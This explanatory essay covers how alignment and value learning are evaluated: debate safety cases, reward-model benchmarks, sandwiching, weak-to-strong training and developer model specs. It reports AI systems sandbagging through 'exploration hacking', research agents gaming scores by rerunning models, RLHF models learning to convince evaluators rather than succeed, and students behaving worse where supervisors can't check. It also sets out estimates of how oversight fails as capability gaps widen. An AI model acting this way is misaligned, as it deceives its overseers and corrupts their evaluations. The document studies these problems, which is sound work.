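| A system that plays this well gives correct answers nearly all the time | Evidence that its arguments are stable and that human judges don't make systematic errors |
| The system stays about as accurate once it is in use | A working arrangement for judging its real work by debate and retraining it often |
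| The errors that remain can't add up to unacceptable harm | A setting in which a few bad actions do little damage |

A high score in debate training is evidence about only the first of these, and it is not conclusive. A system could avoid using certain strong counterarguments so that training never reinforced them, and training would look finished from the outside. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. They propose several ways to detect it, such as training only the opponent for a while and seeing whether it starts to win, but say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

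To argue that good play in the debate leads to correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary process that examines every argument and counterargument and asks a human judge about each line. If that process gives correct answers, and the debate reaches the same verdicts with much less work, then the debate gives correct answers too. Systematic mistakes by the judges would undermine this argument, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

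The developer needs the last claim because some errors will always remain. If a system is wrong in 1% of its actions and takes 2,000 actions before engineers retrain it, about 20 will be wrong. Buhl and colleagues treat these errors as if a hostile and competent planner had chosen them. The developer must then show that 20 such actions couldn't do serious harm. In the sketch, the agent works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that engineers reset after each run. This argument fails where a single error could be disastrous, because retraining would come too late.

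Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with present techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on alignment safety cases for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the debate sketch, which covers training and continued use as well as the decision to deploy.

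The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, and Buhl and colleagues expect people to be less systematically biased about the remaining research questions. Better judges would not be enough to extend the case to an assistant that chooses between the chair and the daily walk. The argument relies on limiting the share of wrong answers, so the developer would first have to say what makes an answer to such a question wrong.

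## Testing a trained system against each standard

Every test needs a right answer to compare with. Depending on the standard, that answer comes from a person's real values, from how things turn out, or from what better-equipped people would conclude. Researchers can seldom observe any of these directly, so most tests use a substitute.

### Distance from a known reward function

In a simulation, researchers write the true reward function themselves, so they can measure how close a learner came to it. A useful measure has to ignore scaling and potential shaping. Comparing the numbers one by one doesn't work, because the errand robot's three reward functions had very different numbers but produced the same trip.

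*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first converts each reward function into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters $A$, $S$ and $S'$ stand for an action and two states drawn at random. A shaping bonus changes these averages as well as the reward for the step itself, and the changes cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between two standard forms over many sampled steps and turns it into a distance:

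$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated reward functions, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The errand robot's three functions are all at distance 0 from each other. In experiments, a learned function's distance from the true one predicted how much reward a policy trained on it would earn, even in new environments. The distance also gives an upper limit on the policy's regret, though the limit is loose if the policy mostly takes steps that the comparison rarely sampled.

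EPIC's averages include steps that could never happen, such as a jump from the pharmacy to another town. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned function outside its training data, where its scores are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances for a single known environment. These distances also ignore changes that move reward between an action's possible results without changing the average. A STARC distance puts upper and lower limits on the worst possible regret, so a large distance proves that the learned function misjudges some pair of policies badly enough to lose substantial true reward.

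Nobody can write down the daughter's true reward function or calculate a learned function's distance from it. Engineers could train two reward models on separate halves of her feedback and measure the distance between them. But if she never reads page four of a care plan, both models will learn the same error and that distance will be small.

The engineers could instead compare the system's choices with hers. One choice that was wrong by her values would show that the system had missed the exact-capture standard, but no number of agreements would show that it had met it. If she and the system agreed on 300 randomly chosen decisions, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Her own choices may also be mistaken, so the engineers would have to ask what she thinks after careful reflection. This would test the system against her improved judgement, as the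 bounded-reasoning standard requires.

### Whether benchmark scores predict good policies

Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers that people or programs have already judged. In most parts of *RewardBench 2* (2025), each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones. The reward model's score is the share of prompts for which it rates the good answer highest, so random guessing would score about 25%.

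For the good-enough standard, what matters is whether a high score leads to a good policy. *RewardBench 2* compares benchmark scores with two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. In PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward model's scores train the policy. Among nine strong reward models that were well matched to the policy, the two highest and two lowest scorers did as follows:

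| Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |

The nine reward models' benchmark scores span almost 19 points, but their PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. The best PPO result came from the model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Benchmark scores predicted best-of-N results somewhat better, with a correlation of about 0.7, but this falls to about 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model. Perhaps any reasonably good reward model is enough for this amount of training. If so, developers can still use the benchmark to rule out bad reward models, but not to choose among good ones.

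*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can recognize what suits a particular user, reports a similar problem. It ranks reward models by benchmark score and by the results of using them, then measures how well the two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For its own benchmark, agreement was 0.37 when the models were used for PPO and 0.26 when they were used for best-of-N sampling. For two older personalized benchmarks, agreement was at most 0.14.

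A weak relation is what the overoptimization experiments would lead us to expect, because a benchmark may not contain the answers that training finds.

Developers can better judge whether a system meets the good-enough standard by testing the trained policy, and better still by recording what happens to the people who use it. They would need to know how often the assistant's care plans harm someone, how badly, and how long families take to notice. The rate of rare disasters is the hardest to measure. If 10,000 plans cause no serious harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 disasters among a million families.

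### Ten failures as a definition of success

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner defined success entirely by scores. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks could measure, including deception, flattery, invented facts and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

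The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Chen and colleagues combined three to five of these shares by taking their geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If the method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

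The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the result. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the 28 human researchers submitted ideas they couldn't revise after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

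These test results are good, and the results on the unseen benchmark and Petri make it unlikely that the agents only learned to pass particular questions. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so using several seems to matter. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents running the same model again in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method.

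The definition of success still leaves out a good deal:

- **Failures without a benchmark.** An agent can't reduce a failure that nobody has measured, and a more capable model may fail in ways that earlier models didn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this.
- **Following instructions.** Scores on a test of precise instruction-following fell for all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost ability allowed this because, with so few test questions, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.
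- **Lasting effects.** Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.
- **What people want.** A model can avoid all ten failures and still serve someone badly. The rota that sent five different carers to the mother's house was honest, unbiased and supported by its sources.

The study therefore supports a claim about ten known faults. To establish that the system meets the good-enough standard, someone would also have to show that the remaining faults are small or that people would catch them in time.

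### Sandwiching

To test the bounded-reasoning standard, researchers need people whose judgement is better than the supervisor's. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a method she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than its supervisors but less than experts. The supervisors oversee the model with help, such as a second AI system that criticizes its answers. The experts take no part until the end, when they grade the outcome. If it falls short, the researchers change the form of help and try again.

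Suppose families review care plans that contain 100 planted faults, which specialist nurses have listed beforehand. Families find 50 alone, an assistant finds 65 alone, and together they find 76. The method has helped, because they find more together than either does alone, but they still miss 24 faults that the nurses know about. Researchers should also count the faults that families noticed at first but dismissed because of the assistant's advice. This count shows whether the assistant sometimes misleads people, which a rising total can hide.

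Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2022. Participants answered exam questions outside their expertise, and questions about long stories they had too little time to read. Their only help was a chat with an unreliable language model. They did much better than they had alone, and better than the model alone. The researchers used answer keys instead of experts to check the answers. Many debate experiments have a similar design.

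Ordinary training on approval can fail a test like this. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train models on reading and programming questions, with evaluators who had only a few minutes for each answer. After training, the models were better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks, so measuring only approval would have shown an improvement. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

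### Weak teachers and strong students

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers also use a small model in place of the human supervisor. In weak-to-strong training, they train the small model on correct labels and then use it to label new examples, where it makes some mistakes. They train a larger model on these flawed labels. They also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have performed.

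The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model trained on true labels scores 90 and the one trained on weak labels scores 78, then

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{78-60}{90-60} = 60\%$$

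The student can outperform its teacher because it learned a lot in earlier training, and the labels mostly indicate which task to apply that knowledge to. As with the families' approvals, the teacher's random mistakes mostly average out, but the student can learn mistakes that have a common cause.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023. Large students nearly always did better than their weak teachers. GPT-4 recovered close to 80% of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2 and the training rule let it keep confident answers that disagreed with the labels. Students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which of two answers people would prefer. This result is the most relevant to value learning, because reward models make the same prediction, and it is also the least encouraging.

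A high PGR can be misleading. If the weak supervisor scores 88, the student 89.5 and the model trained with true labels 90, the PGR is 75%, but the student scores only 1.5 points higher than its supervisor. In the earlier example, a student with a PGR of 60% still gets 22 questions in 100 wrong. PGR also doesn't measure which questions the student gets wrong, and those might include every question about medicines.

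Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on correct answers to easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. This suggests that people could concentrate on labelling the cases they understand. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model find labels without outside supervision, choosing ones that were consistent with each other and easy for it to predict. On several tasks, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The method failed to find an arbitrary preference the researchers had invented, for poems that mention the sun. A model can't discover a preference it has no reason to expect, so someone still has to supply those peculiar to one person, such as the mother's attachment to Maria.

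By 2026, AI systems were doing some of this research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models can help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This is weak evidence about larger gaps in capability, because Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index and the early version had already had some alignment training.

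Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated in 2025 how oversight might change as the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it supervises grows. They had models of different strengths play overseer and opponent in four games, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if trusted models supervised somewhat stronger ones in a chain. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, which in chess means an expected score of about 91%, the estimated success rates were 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. The rates were lower for larger gaps. The games are simple and the figures depend on fitted curves, but the results are a reason not to assume that a method will keep working when the supervised system improves.

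In 2024, Wenkai Yang and colleagues used weak teachers to train stronger student models towards two goals that could conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. The students sometimes behaved well on cases their teacher understood and badly on cases it didn't, and this became more common as the gap in ability grew. A test containing only cases the teacher understands would miss this problem.

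### When there are no experts to check

All these tests depend on someone who knows the right answer. But people most want supervision methods for questions that nobody knows the answer to, and success on questions with known answers is only indirect evidence that a method will work on those.

One reason is that researchers use the known answers to choose their methods. If they try thirty forms of help and keep the one that brings families closest to the nurses' list, some of its advantage will come from luck or be specific to that list. They can reduce this problem by testing the chosen method once on new cases, if experts can grade those cases too.

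A strong model may also behave differently on questions that experts can answer than on questions they can't. Burns and colleagues pointed out that their student models had small models' errors to imitate, and that future systems may find human errors much easier to imitate because they have read so much human writing. They also noted that pretraining data contain human answers to the test tasks, while a superhuman system would need knowledge that appears in no text. Christiano's honest and people-pleasing answerers would give the same answers to any question that experts can answer correctly.

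The experts may also be wrong. In a hospital in 1840, a sandwiching method with medical students as supervisors and professors as graders could have passed despite giving wrong answers, because both groups blamed disease on bad air.

Researchers can gather some evidence about how a system performs on questions that present experts can't answer. They can ask the supervised system for predictions, such as whether the mother will fall within six months, and grade them once the outcome is known. They can also repeat an experiment with increasingly large gaps in ability between supervisor and model and see whether the results get worse. Neither method helps much with questions of value, such as whether the mother's walk is worth the risk of a fall.

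### What developers say they are aiming for

*Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell and published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic uses "good values" to mean care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of "correct" values. It therefore rejects exact capture of a finished list of values. On ordinary tasks, however, Claude is supposed to find the most plausible interpretation of what people want, reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and to consider their deeper goals and unstated expectations. This comes close to same-choice capture in a limited domain.

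Where the stakes are higher, Anthropic relies on the good-enough standard. It writes that humanity doesn't have to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but must "avoid irrecoverable mistakes". It also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical principles, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and might produce harmful values that nobody has noticed. Anthropic applies the bounded-reasoning standard to dependence, accepting only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection".

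OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. This again implies same-choice capture, and it is more ambitious because it extends to unfamiliar cases. OpenAI adds that models must remain faithful to human intent and oversight, which is a good-enough safeguard in case their understanding is wrong. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example that works the same way. A model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

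Other passages in the revised Spec set a higher standard than immediate approval. A model shouldn't infer that someone wants a slanted answer merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discusses guidance on checking with people when they might not endorse a request on reflection. Both imply that the model should reason within limits, and neither company asks its models to work out what would be best for humanity and pursue it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

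These aims can conflict. If the daughter asks for a plan built around a sleeping tablet, the answer depends on whether the assistant aims to follow her intention, protect her mother, or match what the daughter would think after a week with a pharmacist. Anthropic tells Claude to voice concerns but respect people's decisions about their own lives. That guidance doesn't settle this case, because the daughter's decision is about her mother's life. The assistant has to weigh the mother's interests too, and use its judgement about how to do so.

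Developers can test whether a model follows such a document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for this. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the company's admission that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text. But if the document is wrong, a model that follows it could still do something people don't want. Each test result also applies to only one version of the Spec, which OpenAI revised at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026.

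The choice of test cases also matters. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the revised Spec's examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Similarly, a test can show which of the three standards a system meets only if it includes cases like the sleeping tablet, where the standards require different answers.
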